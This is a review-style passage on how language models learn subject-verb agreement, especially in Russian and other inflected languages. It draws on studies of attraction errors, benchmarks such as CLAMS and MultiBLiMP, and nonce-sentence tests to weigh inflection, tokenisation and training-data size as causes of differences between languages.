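Michaelov and Arnett kept the conditions separate in their October 2025 study of English. They used PolyPythia, a family of left-to-right models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Its developers trained each size ten times from different random starting points and saved copies along the way. Michaelov and Arnett tested these copies on sentences such as *The athletes near the bike know*, along with material from a 1992 experiment on people.

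The models first preferred the more frequent *is* to *are*, then matched the verb to the noun just before it. A simplified version of these two stages shows why an average can miss the change:

| Correct sentence | Stage 1: always *is* | Stage 2: match the noun just before |
|---|---|---|
| *The athlete near the bike is* | right | right |
| *The athlete near the bikes is* | right | wrong |
| *The athletes near the bike are* | wrong | wrong |
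| *The athletes near the bikes are* | wrong | right |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Two of the four answers reverse, but the average stays the same. The real models followed this pattern only roughly. Their accuracy in the separate conditions began to change at around step 128 of training, but their average accuracy barely improved, and sometimes fell, until somewhere between steps 256 and 512.

Other verbs went through the same stages with singular and plural reversed. *Admire* is more frequent than *admires*, so the models first preferred the plural form everywhere. For verbs whose singular form takes two tokens, the preceding noun also began to influence the models' choice later in training. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models first learn how frequent each token is, then which tokens follow one another, then longer sequences. When *admires* is split, its ending is two tokens away from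 the noun, so predicting the ending from the noun requires a longer sequence.

In the second stage, the models show a different kind of attraction from people. They fail on both *The athletes near the bike are* and *The athlete near the bikes is*, whereas people have trouble mainly with the second. The direction in which accuracy falls also depends on which verb form is more frequent, so a study that used only *is* and *are* could mistake a frequency effect for the human asymmetry. The study is exploratory and covers only small English models, with attractors inside prepositional phrases. Repeating it in Russian would be interesting because a past-tense verb there has four forms and the nearest noun often has a case ending that rules it out as the subject.

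### Comparing surprisal with human errors

Accuracy records only which of two forms a model prefers. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(word) = −log P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Turk and Neu cite a series of studies in which reading times rise in proportion to surprisal. Researchers can therefore give a model the sentences that people read and check whether its surprisal at the verb rises and falls with their reading times. If a plural attractor makes the wrong verb *are* less surprising, the model shows attraction. Ryu and Lewis found this pattern in English in 2021.

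An attractor makes wrong verbs easier for people to read but doesn't noticeably slow them down on correct ones. Surprisal can reproduce this asymmetry almost automatically. Suppose that after *The key to the cabinet* a model gives *is* a probability of 0.30 and *are* 0.01, and that changing *cabinet* to *cabinets* moves 0.03 from *is* to *are*. The surprisal of *are* falls by 2 bits, because its probability is now four times as high, while the surprisal of *is* rises by only 0.15 bits. The model in this example never searches its memory for a subject, so a match with people on this point is weak evidence that a model finds subjects the way people do.

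Syncretism is a harder test. Turk and Neu took sentences from earlier experiments in four languages and measured the surprisal of the incorrect plural verb after a plural attractor and after a singular one. They subtracted the surprisal after the singular attractor from the surprisal after the plural one, so a more negative number means stronger attraction.

| Language | Attractors compared | People | Models |
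|---|---|---|---|
| English | *gardens* (could be nominative) and *elves'* (could not) | more errors with *gardens* | −2.01 with *gardens*, −0.54 with *elves'* |
| German | *die Demonstrationen* (could be nominative) and *den Demonstrationen* (could not) | more errors with *die* | −0.60 with *die*, −0.66 with *den* |
| Turkish | ambiguous and unambiguous forms | no difference | no difference |
| Russian | plurals like *polja* 'fields' (could be nominative) and *vecherinok* 'parties' (could not), and singulars that look plural | more errors with *polja*; singulars that look plural also mislead | only a partial match; no human-like effect of singulars that look plural |

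The English result is the clearest, but case may not be the cause. The subjects were phrases like *the statue in the elves' gardens*, in which *gardens* comes right before the verb. To measure the effect of *elves'*, Turk and Neu compared *the elf's gardens* with *the elves' gardens*, where *gardens* is plural in both. A model that gave more weight to the last noun would produce the same numbers.

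The German sentences don't have this problem, since the attractor is the last noun in both versions, and the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous forms almost disappears in them. Turk and Neu count German among the languages in which models replicate the human results. The model does show attraction, but the figures give little evidence of an effect of syncretism, and Turk and Neu acknowledge in their discussion that the model underpredicts this effect.

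They also looked at attention in masked models, which is the weight a model gives to each of the other words when it processes a particular one. If attention at the verb is spread more evenly over the candidate nouns, the nouns are presumably competing more. In English, a plural attractor increased this spread when it was *gardens* but not when it was *elves'*. In German, a plural attractor made almost no difference with either article.

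Turk and Neu tested the small version of ruGPT-3 on Russian sentences from Slioussar's 2018 study. The model differs most clearly from people on singular attractors that look plural, such as *stat'i*. A model can tell this form from the nominative plural only by its context. In *material dlja stat'i*, the preposition *dlja* 'for' requires the genitive, so *stat'i* must be singular. People are misled by the form anyway and make more errors than the model on these sentences. Turk and Neu conclude that models rely more on the surrounding syntax here, and they note that Bazhukov and colleagues also found only a partial match with people in 2024.

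Another approach is to give the model a human limitation. Retrieval theories attribute attraction to the difficulty of finding one noun among several in memory, and *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* limits the model's memory. The experiments also cover semantic attraction, in which a noun interferes because its meaning makes it a plausible subject. When a sentence contained both kinds of attraction, their effects generally added up, as expected if people search by meaning and grammatical features at once.

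No study of models appears to have tested the asymmetry that Slioussar and Malko found in reading, where feminine and neuter heads allow attraction and masculine heads do not. Grouping the pairs in RuBLiMP's gender set by the gender of the subject would give a first look. But masculine forms are the most frequent, and a model that favoured them would also make more errors with feminine subjects and masculine attractors. Separating the two causes would require the control used in the reading experiments, a feminine subject followed by another feminine noun. If attraction plays a part, the model should give the wrong predicate *byl snizhen* a higher probability after *nagruzka na sektor*, where the second noun is masculine, than after *nagruzka na otrasl'*, where both nouns are feminine.

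## Does rich inflection make agreement easier or harder to learn?

Plural attractors mislead Russian readers when their form could be nominative, as with *dokumenty* 'documents', but apparently not when it couldn't be, as with *statej* 'articles'. When predicting the verb, a language model could likewise ignore any noun whose ending shows that it can't be the subject.

English gives a model less help in finding the subject. In *The farmer near the parents smiles*, *parents* has the same form it would have as a subject, whereas Russian would put it in an oblique case such as the instrumental *roditeljami*. Russian also marks number on more words. In *Novye lampy pogasli* 'The new lamps went out', all three words are marked as plural, so a model that knows little about *lampy* can still get its number from *novye*. In the English sentence, only *lamps* shows number.

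But inflection also makes learning harder, because each form of a word occurs less often. *Novyj* 'new' has 12 different forms, while English *new* has one. If both words occur 12,000 times in the training text, each Russian form occurs 1,000 times on average, and the rarer ones much less often. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, describes this rarity as a common explanation for weaker results in richly inflected languages. A model has to generalise from the forms it has seen often to the others, even when the rules are regular. Rare forms are also more likely to split into several tokens.

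Rich inflection can make agreement both easier and harder to learn. The difficulty should shrink as the training text grows, because even rare forms then become familiar, while the benefit should remain. A comparison between languages is therefore not very informative unless the models were trained on similar amounts of text.

### Five languages, equal training text

In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020) compared languages by rebuilding Marvin and Linzen's English templates in French, German, Hebrew and Russian. They called the resulting collection CLAMS. Each pair of test sentences contrasts a singular with a plural predicate in the third person. For each language, they trained LSTMs on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia from five random starting points and averaged the results.

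They expected richer inflection to help, and the averages seemed to support this. The English models were right on 77 per cent of pairs, the French on 83, the Russian on 85, the Hebrew on 88 and the German on 90.

The differences come mainly from the harder constructions. When a relative clause with its own object separated the subject from its verb, as in *The officers that love the chef are old*, scores were 60 per cent in English and 88 per cent in Russian. With a prepositional phrase in between, they were 63 per cent in English and 76 per cent in Russian. Russian had almost no advantage across an object relative clause, as in *Fermery, kotorykh tantsory khotjat, bol'shie* 'The farmers that the dancers want are big', where scores were 55 per cent in English and 60 per cent in Russian.

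Case would explain this pattern well. In the sentence about the officers, 'the chef' is an object, so its Russian form is accusative, and a Russian noun after a preposition isn't nominative either. But *tantsory* 'dancers' is the subject of its own clause, so it is nominative, like *fermery* 'farmers', and its ending can't rule it out as the subject of the main verb. Hebrew marks definite objects with the word *et*, and German often marks them on the article. Scores with the clause about the chef were over 90 per cent in both languages, but 71 per cent in French, which has no such marking on nouns.

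However, a detail of the test sentences undermines this explanation. Mueller and colleagues had begun every sentence with a small letter. When they repeated the test with a capital, English and French improved sharply:

| Construction | English | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a subject relative clause | 60 → 84% | 71 → 94% | 94 → 91% | 88 → 90% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 63 → 81% | 74 → 94% | 89 → 92% | 76 → 79% |
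| Across an object relative clause | 55 → 64% | 52 → 57% | 81 → 82% | 60 → 61% |
| All seven constructions | 77 → 83% | 83 → 90% | 90 → 89% | 85 → 86% |

Hebrew has no capital letters, so its scores stay the same. Mueller and colleagues relay the explanation that *The* with a capital nearly always begins a sentence, so the next noun is probably the subject, while *the* can come before almost any noun. Russian has no articles, so a capital letter adds less information.

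Ordinary text has capitals, so the second figure in each cell is the fairer one. On those figures, French does better than Russian on two of the three hard constructions, even though its nouns have no case endings. Case may still help a Russian model, but an English or French model can find the subject by other means. Punctuation may also contribute. Táboas García and Wanner point out that Russian encloses relative clauses in commas, which are a cue to structure. The German sentences in CLAMS also have these commas, but the English, French and Hebrew ones do not.

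The design also leaves out much of the difficulty that inflection adds. Each LSTM had a vocabulary of only the 50,000 most common words in its language, and Mueller and colleagues replaced any test word outside that list with a more common one. A richly inflected language has many more forms outside the list, but the test excludes them.

### How strong is the trend?

To measure inflection, Mueller and colleagues used an index based on the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database of grammatical features. The index takes 27 or 28 features of a language's word forms, scales each from 0 to 1 and averages them. They then calculated the rank correlation between this index and accuracy. For n languages,

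ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With all five languages, it was 0.4. Without German, which has the highest accuracy but less inflection than Russian or Hebrew by this index, it was 1.0.

A perfect correlation means less with four languages, because they can be arranged in only 24 orders and would fall into the predicted one by chance once in 24 times. A chance match is more likely than that here, because Mueller and colleagues left German out after seeing the results. Of the 120 possible orders of five languages, 17, or about one in seven, give a perfect correlation if one language is dropped. With all five included, 31 of the 120, or about one in four, give a correlation of 0.4 or higher. Mueller and colleagues call the trend very preliminary. With capital letters,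 the correlation falls to 0.2, and without German it is 0.4, a figure calculated from the published averages.

It is still unclear why models do well on German. Mueller and colleagues suggest that German may be easier because it marks case on separate words (the articles), because of its word order, or because it capitalizes all nouns. The German test sentences may also be easier than those in the other languages. When Taktasheva and colleagues ran 17 multilingual models on CLAMS, 11 of them, including models as different as mBERT and Llama, scored higher on German than on the other four languages.

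### A reversal that may come from the scoring

Mueller and colleagues also tested mBERT, and the trend reversed. The model did best in English and worst in Russian and Hebrew. They suggest that the model's list of about 110,000 tokens, which all its languages share, covers the Latin alphabet much better than Cyrillic or Hebrew script.

Another possible cause is the scoring method. They hid the verb and compared the model's scores for its two forms, skipping any pair in which either form was missing from the model's list of tokens. This left only 80 pairs for simple agreement in Russian and 20 in Hebrew. All the counts for this construction are multiples of 20, so the Hebrew result probably comes from a single verb. No pairs were left for long coordinated phrases in Russian, such as 'The author knows many foreign languages and likes to watch television'.

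Taktasheva and colleagues later scored the whole sentence by pseudo-perplexity, which can handle verbs that split into several tokens. The table shows the results for the five languages from least to most inflected, an order implied by the published correlations.

| Language | LSTM | LSTM, with capitals | mBERT, verb only | mBERT, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 83% | 93.4% | 65.7% |
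| German | 90% | 89% | 90.6% | 84.1% |
| French | 83% | 90% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Russian | 85% | 86% | 67.6% | 83.3% |
| Hebrew | 88% | 88% | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Rank correlation with inflection | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Between the two columns for mBERT, the correlation goes from −0.9 to about 0.1, and Russian goes from last place to second. However, the columns don't cover exactly the same sentences. The verb-only averages use the five constructions that had usable pairs in every language. The whole-sentence figures include two more constructions for Russian, and the English set has several that the other languages lack.

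These differences aren't enough to explain the change. With verb-only scoring, mBERT averaged 87 per cent in English even when Mueller and colleagues included the extra English constructions, 21 points more than with whole-sentence scoring. In Russian, even if mBERT got every pair right in the two added constructions, it would need about 76 per cent on the other five to reach 83.3, well above the 67.6 it had before. So the scoring, together with the choice of pairs it allowed, probably caused much of the reversal.

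Neither method is clearly better. Verb-only scoring leaves out most Russian verbs, and the few that remain may well be unrepresentative. Pseudo-perplexity includes the omitted verbs, but it can give far too high a score to words that are split into several tokens. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same pairs, limited to verbs that are single tokens.

### Problems with the Russian sentences

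The Russian part of CLAMS also has its own faults. Taktasheva and colleagues found only 60 per cent of sampled pairs plausible. Another 20 per cent were semantically implausible, such as a pair about doctors whom the leaders want and who are big. In 15 per cent, the pair did not isolate the agreement error. For example, *Klienty govorjat i zhdali* 'The clients are speaking and were waiting' mixes two tenses even in the supposedly correct version. The remaining 5 per cent were repetitive or cut off.

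With a sample of 50, the true share of plausible pairs could be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. The judges also made a competing benchmark, though their examples are easy to check.

The small vocabulary is a more serious problem than the odd meanings. A phrase like "big doctors" still needs a plural adjective in Russian, and it is equally odd in both sentences of a pair. But the 40,100 grammatical Russian sentences contain only 126 different tokens, including punctuation marks, and follow 70 syntactic patterns. If a model gives the wrong form of one verb a higher probability, the mistake recurs in thousands of pairs. A difference of a few points between two languages could therefore come from the choice of a few words.

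### Changing only the grammar

Russian and English differ in more than inflection, including their alphabets, word order and the topics people write about, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of inflection. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen avoided this problem in 2019 by creating artificial versions of English. According to Mueller and colleagues, LSTMs in that study predicted agreement more accurately in a version with added case markers than in ordinary English.

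This is better evidence that case helps than a comparison of natural languages, because the rest of the language stays the same. For example, if English marked subjects with the ending *-ka*, the sentence about the farmer would become *The farmerka near the parents smiles*, and a model could find the controller by looking for *-ka*. It is less certain how far the result applies to Russian, because an invented marker can have exactly one meaning, while syncretism makes many Russian endings ambiguous.

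Basque shows how complicated natural inflection can be. A Basque verb agrees with its subject, its direct object and its indirect object:

*Gizonak emakumeari liburuak eman dizkio.*
'The man has given the books to the woman.'

In 2018, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Tyers trained LSTMs to predict agreement in Basque, and the models did worse than earlier results for English would have suggested. A Basque auxiliary can agree with the subject, the object and the indirect object. For example, *dizkio* shows that the giver and the receiver are singular and that the things given are plural. Nouns have case endings, but the same ending can mark different roles and numbers, as *-ak* does in *gizonak* 'the man' (subject, singular) and *liburuak* 'the books' (object, plural).

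The two studies are compatible. A consistent case marker makes the controller easier to find, while the Basque task requires a model to find several controllers using endings that are sometimes ambiguous. Swahili is difficult for a different reason, because its nouns fall into many classes and other words have to match the class. Kryvosheieva and Levy tested transformers on both Basque and Swahili agreement in 2025. Táboas García and Wanner list Basque, Swahili, Hebrew and Russian among the languages on which transformers have done worse than on English.

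### From five languages to 101

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 101 languages and 128,321 pairs. Its program takes sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages annotated with a common grammatical scheme, rather than translating templates. It finds a subject and its verb or participle, then replaces the verb or participle with a form that differs in number, person or gender. The new form comes from a database of inflected words or from the annotated texts.

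A program that works on 101 languages can easily produce "errors" that are perfectly good sentences. Turkish is the clearest case. *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar* 'The boys are walking' has a plural verb, but *Oğlanlar yürüyor*, with a singular verb, is also correct and more common. To detect this, Jumelet and colleagues counted how often the verb matches its subject in each language:

| Subject before the verb | Dutch | Turkish |
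|---|---|---|
| Plural subject with a plural verb | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Singular subject with a singular verb | 98.8% | 97.5% |

MultiBLiMP then tested whether the true rate of agreement was above or below 90 per cent for each feature and word order, and dropped the cases that were clearly below. As a result, its Turkish part tests verbs with singular subjects but not with plural ones. A translated template would have penalised a model for using the verb form that most Turkish speakers use with plural subjects. Because the check relies on averages, it misses some exceptions within a language. Apart from spot checks, nobody has read through the pairs.

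MultiBLiMP contains up to 100 pairs for each combination of features and word order. The sampling favours rarer kinds of sentence, including those with attractors. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested newer models on a version with 3,832 Russian pairs.

The table compares four sets of models in nine languages, none of which had chat training. Goldfish is a family of small models with 125 million parameters, each trained on a single language. Jumelet and colleagues used the versions trained on one gigabyte of text, so the languages in that column had equal amounts of data. The other three are large multilingual models, whose training data contains far more English than Estonian. The Gemma 4 figures come from Chen and Jumelet, and the rest come from Jumelet and colleagues.

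| Language | Goldfish | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| French | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| German | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Russian | 94.5% | 97.4% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Turkish | 93.6% | 89.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Finnish | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| Estonian | 96.2% | 79.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Icelandic | 98.4% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
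| Hebrew | 85.9% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 91.8% |

Finnish and Estonian are closely related, and both have many cases and verbs that agree in person and number. Llama 3 did nearly 12 points worse in Estonian than in Finnish, but the two Goldfish models, trained on equal amounts of data, have the same score. Finnish has about five times as many speakers and presumably much more text online, so the amount of data is the obvious explanation for Llama's gap. The results for Icelandic, another richly inflected language with few speakers, are similar. Llama 3 did poorly on it, but a much smaller model trained only on Icelandic scored 98.4 per cent, more than the English Goldfish model scored on English.

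In Russian, Gemma 4 made errors on about 15 of the 3,832 pairs. It scored slightly higher than in English, but the difference may not mean much because the English part has only 770 pairs and tests different features. Comparing languages down a column is always risky for this reason. The test is harder for a language whose verbs mark gender than for one whose verbs mark only number and person. Comparing across a row is safer because the sentences are nearly the same.

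Large models can handle subject agreement even in Basque. Gemma 3 was right on 97.1 per cent of the 273 Basque pairs. These pairs test only agreement with the subject, so they leave out most of what made Basque difficult for LSTMs.

Hebrew is an exception: every model in the table does comparatively badly on it, including the one with equal data. Jumelet and colleagues don't specifically explain this result. The cause may be that Hebrew spelling omits most vowels, which can make different forms of a verb look the same, or some of the test pairs may be faulty.

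### What predicts a correct answer

Jumelet and colleagues also analysed individual pairs. They subtracted the log-probability a model gave the incorrect sentence from the one it gave the correct sentence, and used a regression to estimate how this difference depends on several properties of the pair.

| Property | Effect on the preference for the correct sentence |
|---|---|
| Agreement in person, as opposed to number or gender | stronger |
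| An attractor between subject and verb | weaker |
| An intervening noun that matches the subject | stronger |
| Greater distance between subject and verb | not weaker |
| A sentence that the model finds improbable | much weaker |
| A correct form that splits into more tokens than the wrong one | weaker |
| More web text in the language | stronger in large multilingual models, but not in Goldfish |

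The last row supports the explanation in terms of data. If languages with little text online also had harder grammar, the Goldfish models should do worse in them even with equal training data, but they don't. The control is imperfect because some small languages have less than a gigabyte of text and 31 of the 101 languages have no Goldfish model.

The row on tokens concerns inflection more directly, because a language with many rare forms has more correct forms that split into several tokens. Inflection therefore lowers a language's score partly because of the list of tokens, which developers can change.

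A simple explanation for the advantage of person is that first- and second-person subjects are nearly always one of a few pronouns, such as *ja* 'I' or *vy* 'you', which a model can learn one by one, whereas number and gender depend on thousands of different nouns. In RuBLiMP, however, several multilingual models did worst on person.

Chen and Jumelet divide the languages into four groups by the amount of text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. For Gemma 4 before chat training, average accuracy rises steeply and then levels off:

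| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 million | 36 | 68.6% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 88.2% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 97.8% |
| more than 100 billion (includes English and Russian) | 7 | 98.9% |

The lowest group includes long-dead languages such as Hittite and Gothic, and some of its test sets are tiny: the one for Tupinambá, a language of Brazil, has nine pairs. The top two groups, which include Russian and Turkish as well as English and Dutch, are more informative about inflection. Their average scores for this model differ by only about one point.

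There is also some direct evidence that models lose rarer forms more easily. Chen and Jumelet found that chat training made the Gemma 4 model get some pairs wrong that it had previously got right. This happened more often with less common feature values: 11.7 per cent of pairs with third-person forms, 17.1 per cent with second-person forms, 21.5 per cent with plurals and 37.4 per cent with duals, forms that some languages use for exactly two things. These percentages cover all the languages together, though, and only some of them have duals, so part of the difference may come from the languages rather than the rarity of the forms.

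### Russian beside Spanish, Italian and Portuguese

Táboas García and Wanner covered only four languages, but linguists wrote all the sentences by hand. Their conclusion is that the models showed no significant difference between Russian and the three Romance languages. Their score, which rewards a strong preference for the correct form, shows why a ranking of languages would be misleading:

| Model | Spanish | Italian | Portuguese | Russian |
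|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salamandra-7B | 0.953 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.917 |
| XLM-R | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| Best model for the one language | 0.922 | 0.911 | 0.945 | 0.916 |

Russian is last for Salamandra and first for XLM-R. The shares of training data partly fit this pattern, since Salamandra had nearly three times as much Spanish as Russian, and XLM-R had over five times as much Russian as Spanish. But Salamandra did very well in Portuguese, which made up only 2.2 per cent of its data. The large amount of Spanish may have helped more with Portuguese than with Russian, because Spanish and Portuguese have similar vocabulary and grammar.

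A multilingual model doesn't always benefit from related structures. Mueller and colleagues trained one LSTM on all five of their languages. It had five times as much text as each single-language model but did worse in every language, scoring 76 per cent in Russian compared with 85 for the Russian-only model. The languages seemed to compete for capacity in the shared network. Mueller and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for one language, so a bigger network might have done better. The much larger models of 2025 and 2026 show little sign of the problem in languages with plenty of data.

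### Inflection, tokens or data?

Outside the study of agreement, researchers have long tried to explain why models predict text less well in some languages than in others. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) summarises how the answer has changed. In 2018, Cotterell and colleagues suggested that complex inflection makes a language harder to model. A year later, Mielke and colleagues found that simple statistics, such as the number of different words, predicted a model's performance better than linguistic properties did. This doesn't rule out inflection as a cause, because a language in which every adjective has 12 forms will have more different words.

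*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024) compares two types of language. In an agglutinative language such as Turkish, a word carries a string of endings with one meaning each, as in *ev-ler-de* 'in the houses', where *-ler* marks the plural and *-de* means 'in'. In a fusional language, one ending does several jobs, like *-akh* in Russian *v domakh* 'in the houses', which is both plural and locative. Models do worse on agglutinative languages, and the paper tests three possible reasons:

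- Tokens may cut across the boundaries between stems and endings. To test this, the researchers built a measure of how well tokens match those boundaries, with data for 22 languages. They found no evidence that it explains the gap.
- The general quality of the tokens may be lower. There was some evidence for this.
- The amounts of training text may be unequal. This explained the most, but only after a correction for how compactly each language is stored.

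The correction matters for Russian because the standard encoding of text uses two bytes for a Cyrillic letter and one for an English letter. A gigabyte of Russian therefore holds only a little over half as many letters as a gigabyte of English, so a Russian model trained on a gigabyte gets much less text than an English one. The gap shrank the most once the amounts of text were comparable, and the paper concludes that a language's type of inflection does not make it harder or easier for a model.

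*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* reaches a similar view. It attributes much of the apparent difficulty to how developers split words, divide up the token vocabulary and sample training data, and reports that the gap becomes much smaller when researchers even these out. But it disagrees about whether matching tokens to the boundaries between stems and endings helps. It cites studies in which doing so substantially reduced the gap, and argues that a model generalises less well if the same ending is sometimes one token and sometimes parts of others. The question remains open, though the studies may not conflict as much as they seem to, since a method of splitting words can help for reasons other than matching these boundaries.

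Most of this work measures how well a model predicts text in general, so applying it to agreement also calls for caution. Mueller and colleagues found no strong link across languages between perplexity and accuracy on agreement. Their Russian LSTM had the lowest perplexity of the five but only the third-highest accuracy. A language could be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to finding the controller.

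For agreement itself, the evidence suggests that the gaps come mainly from the amount of training text rather than from inflection. The best support is that models score equally on Finnish and Estonian when trained on equal amounts of data, and that recent models are nearly perfect in Russian. This evidence is weaker for small effects. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP fairly simple because Goldfish models average 95.8 per cent on it across European languages. With so few errors left, the test could easily fail to detect a modest advantage from case endings or a modest disadvantage from rare forms.

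Russian would be a good language for measuring both effects. To estimate how much rare word forms hurt accuracy, one could sort test pairs by the frequency of the correct form while keeping the verb and the structure the same. To estimate how much case endings help, one could compare attractors like *dokumenty*, which can be nominative, with ones like *statej*, which cannot. Repeating this with models trained on 10 million, 100 million and a billion words would show whether rare forms become less of a problem with more text and whether case endings still help.

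## Can a model pass the tests on surface cues?

Recent models choose the right form in nearly all of MultiBLiMP's Russian pairs, but a sentence often contains several clues to that form. In *Koty vo dvore mjaukali* 'The cats in the yard were meowing', a model could choose the plural *mjaukali* because that word often occurs near *koty* 'cats' and hardly ever near 'yard'. In other sentences, the right form is the more frequent one, or the noun nearest the verb is the subject.

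In Russian, a word that repeats the controller's features can also stand closer to the target:

| Sentence | Plural words before *pogasli* 'went out' (PL) |
|---|---|
| *Lampy v uglu zala pogasli* 'The lamps in the corner of the hall went out' | *lampy* 'lamps' |
| *Lampy v uglu zala, sovsem starye, pogasli* 'The lamps in the corner of the hall, quite old ones, went out' | *lampy*, *starye* 'old' |
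| *Lampy v uglu zala mignuli i pogasli* 'The lamps in the corner of the hall flickered and went out' | *lampy*, *mignuli* 'flickered' |

In the first sentence, both nouns between *lampy* and the verb are singular, so a model has to get the plural from *lampy* itself. In the others, it can copy the number of *starye* or *mignuli*, which are next to the verb or close to it, without identifying the subject.

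### Grammatical nonsense

Gulordava and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment to remove clues that come from meaning or from words that often occur together. They took sentences in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text. They used a program to find pairs of grammatically linked words with at least three words between them, and grouped the pairs into constructions by the word classes involved. They kept a construction only if the two words always matched in number and the treebank had at least ten singular and ten plural examples.

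Gulordava and colleagues call the first word of a pair the cue, and the model has to predict the second. The cue can be a word other than the controller, such as an adjective before its noun or the first of two verbs with the same subject, like *mignuli* in the last sentence about the lamps.

They then made nine nonce versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word of the same class and grammatical features. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. The meanings of the other words don't favor *finds* over *find*, so a model can only use the grammar to choose between them.

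For each language, LSTMs were trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia to predict the next word. The test was whether they gave the correct form a higher probability than the same word in the other number. The table compares these networks with three simpler methods. One always picks the more frequent form, one counts sequences of up to five words, and one is an LSTM that can use only a five-word window.

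| | Russian | Hebrew | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructions | 21 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Original sentences | 442 | 373 | 119 | 41 |
| More frequent form, nonce | 54.0% | 63.1% | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| Five-word counts, nonce | 56.8% | 61.7% | 52.8% | 43.4% |
| Five-word LSTM, original | 91.5% | 90.9% | 81.8% | 70.2% |
| Five-word LSTM, nonce | 85.7% | 77.5% | 78.0% | 58.2% |
| Full LSTM, original | 96.1% | 94.7% | 92.1% | 81.0% |
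| Full LSTM, nonce | 88.8% | 80.8% | 85.5% | 74.1% |

The full Russian LSTM scored only about 7 points lower on sentences that made no sense, so typical word pairings can explain only a small part of its success. It can't have relied on memorised word sequences either, since the count-based method did barely better than always picking the more frequent form.

Italian speakers who took the same test also did worse on the nonce sentences, choosing the right form in 88.4 per cent of them and 94.5 per cent of the originals. These scores were about 2 to 3 points higher than the LSTM's. The speakers and the LSTM both did well on phrases like *un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile* 'a useless but at least festive and youthful film', where the cue is *inutile* 'useless' and the word to predict is *giovanile* 'youthful'. Gulordava and colleagues point out that *festivo* 'festive', which is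 closer to *giovanile*, is also singular and so gives the same information.

### What the Russian result leaves open

The 21 Russian constructions don't include subject-verb agreement. A noun before a Russian verb may be its object, as in *Kotov uvidela sobaka* 'The dog saw the cats', where *kotov* 'cats' is plural and *uvidela* 'saw' is singular. The program dropped the whole construction because of a few such examples. The 88.8 per cent therefore shows that the LSTM could match number across several words, but not that it could find the subject of a Russian verb.

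The LSTM with the five-word window came close to that score, with 85.7 per cent. On nonce sentences, the full network beat it by 3 points in Russian and 16 in English. A likely reason for the smaller gap in Russian is that the nonce sentences keep the agreement marks on nearby words, and English has few such marks. For example, the last sentence about the lamps could become *Knigi v gorode kota speli i uekhali* 'The books in the cat's town sang and left'. It makes no sense, but the plural *speli* 'sang' is still two words before the plural *uekhali* 'left'.

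However, the window doesn't cleanly separate local marks from the cue. When exactly three words come between the cue and the word to predict, the whole span is five words, so the limited LSTM had the cue available too. The average number of intervening words ranged from 3.6 in Hebrew to 4.5 in Italian. For the Hebrew average to be that low, at least two in five Hebrew sentences must have had exactly three, and many Russian sentences presumably did too.

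The comparison with English is also weak because it rests on 41 original English sentences from two constructions. In one, a clause separates the subject from its verb, and in the other, a conjunction joins two verbs. Only the second construction appears in all four languages. On nonce sentences of this type, the full LSTM scored 86.7 per cent in Russian and 82.5 in English, a much smaller gap than the overall one. Gulordava and colleagues don't give separate results for the five-word LSTM on this construction. In Hebrew, the full network's advantage on nonce sentences was also only about 3 points, so the choice of constructions may matter as much as anything specific to Russian.

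The LSTM with the short window still did far better than the counts with the same five words, at 85.7 per cent against 56.8. It had evidently learned which words are singular and which are plural, and could apply this to combinations it had never seen. The Russian result doesn't show whether the network needed to find a particular word in the structure of the sentence.

In *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, Baroni (2019) discusses a similar objection, that the network may just give every verb the number of the first noun. Baroni, who took part in the 2018 study, replies with evidence from inside the network.

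### Frequent forms and new combinations

A model that only remembered which nouns and verbs go together should fail on pairs it has never seen. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia, so they knew exactly what was in its training text. They tested it on natural sentences and on nonce sentences such as *The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect*. A pair counted as unseen if the model had seen the noun and the verb separately but never in the same sentence.

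| Errors when the subject and verb were | Natural, seen | Natural, unseen | Nonce, seen | Nonce, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the more frequent verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Pick the more frequent noun-verb pair | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

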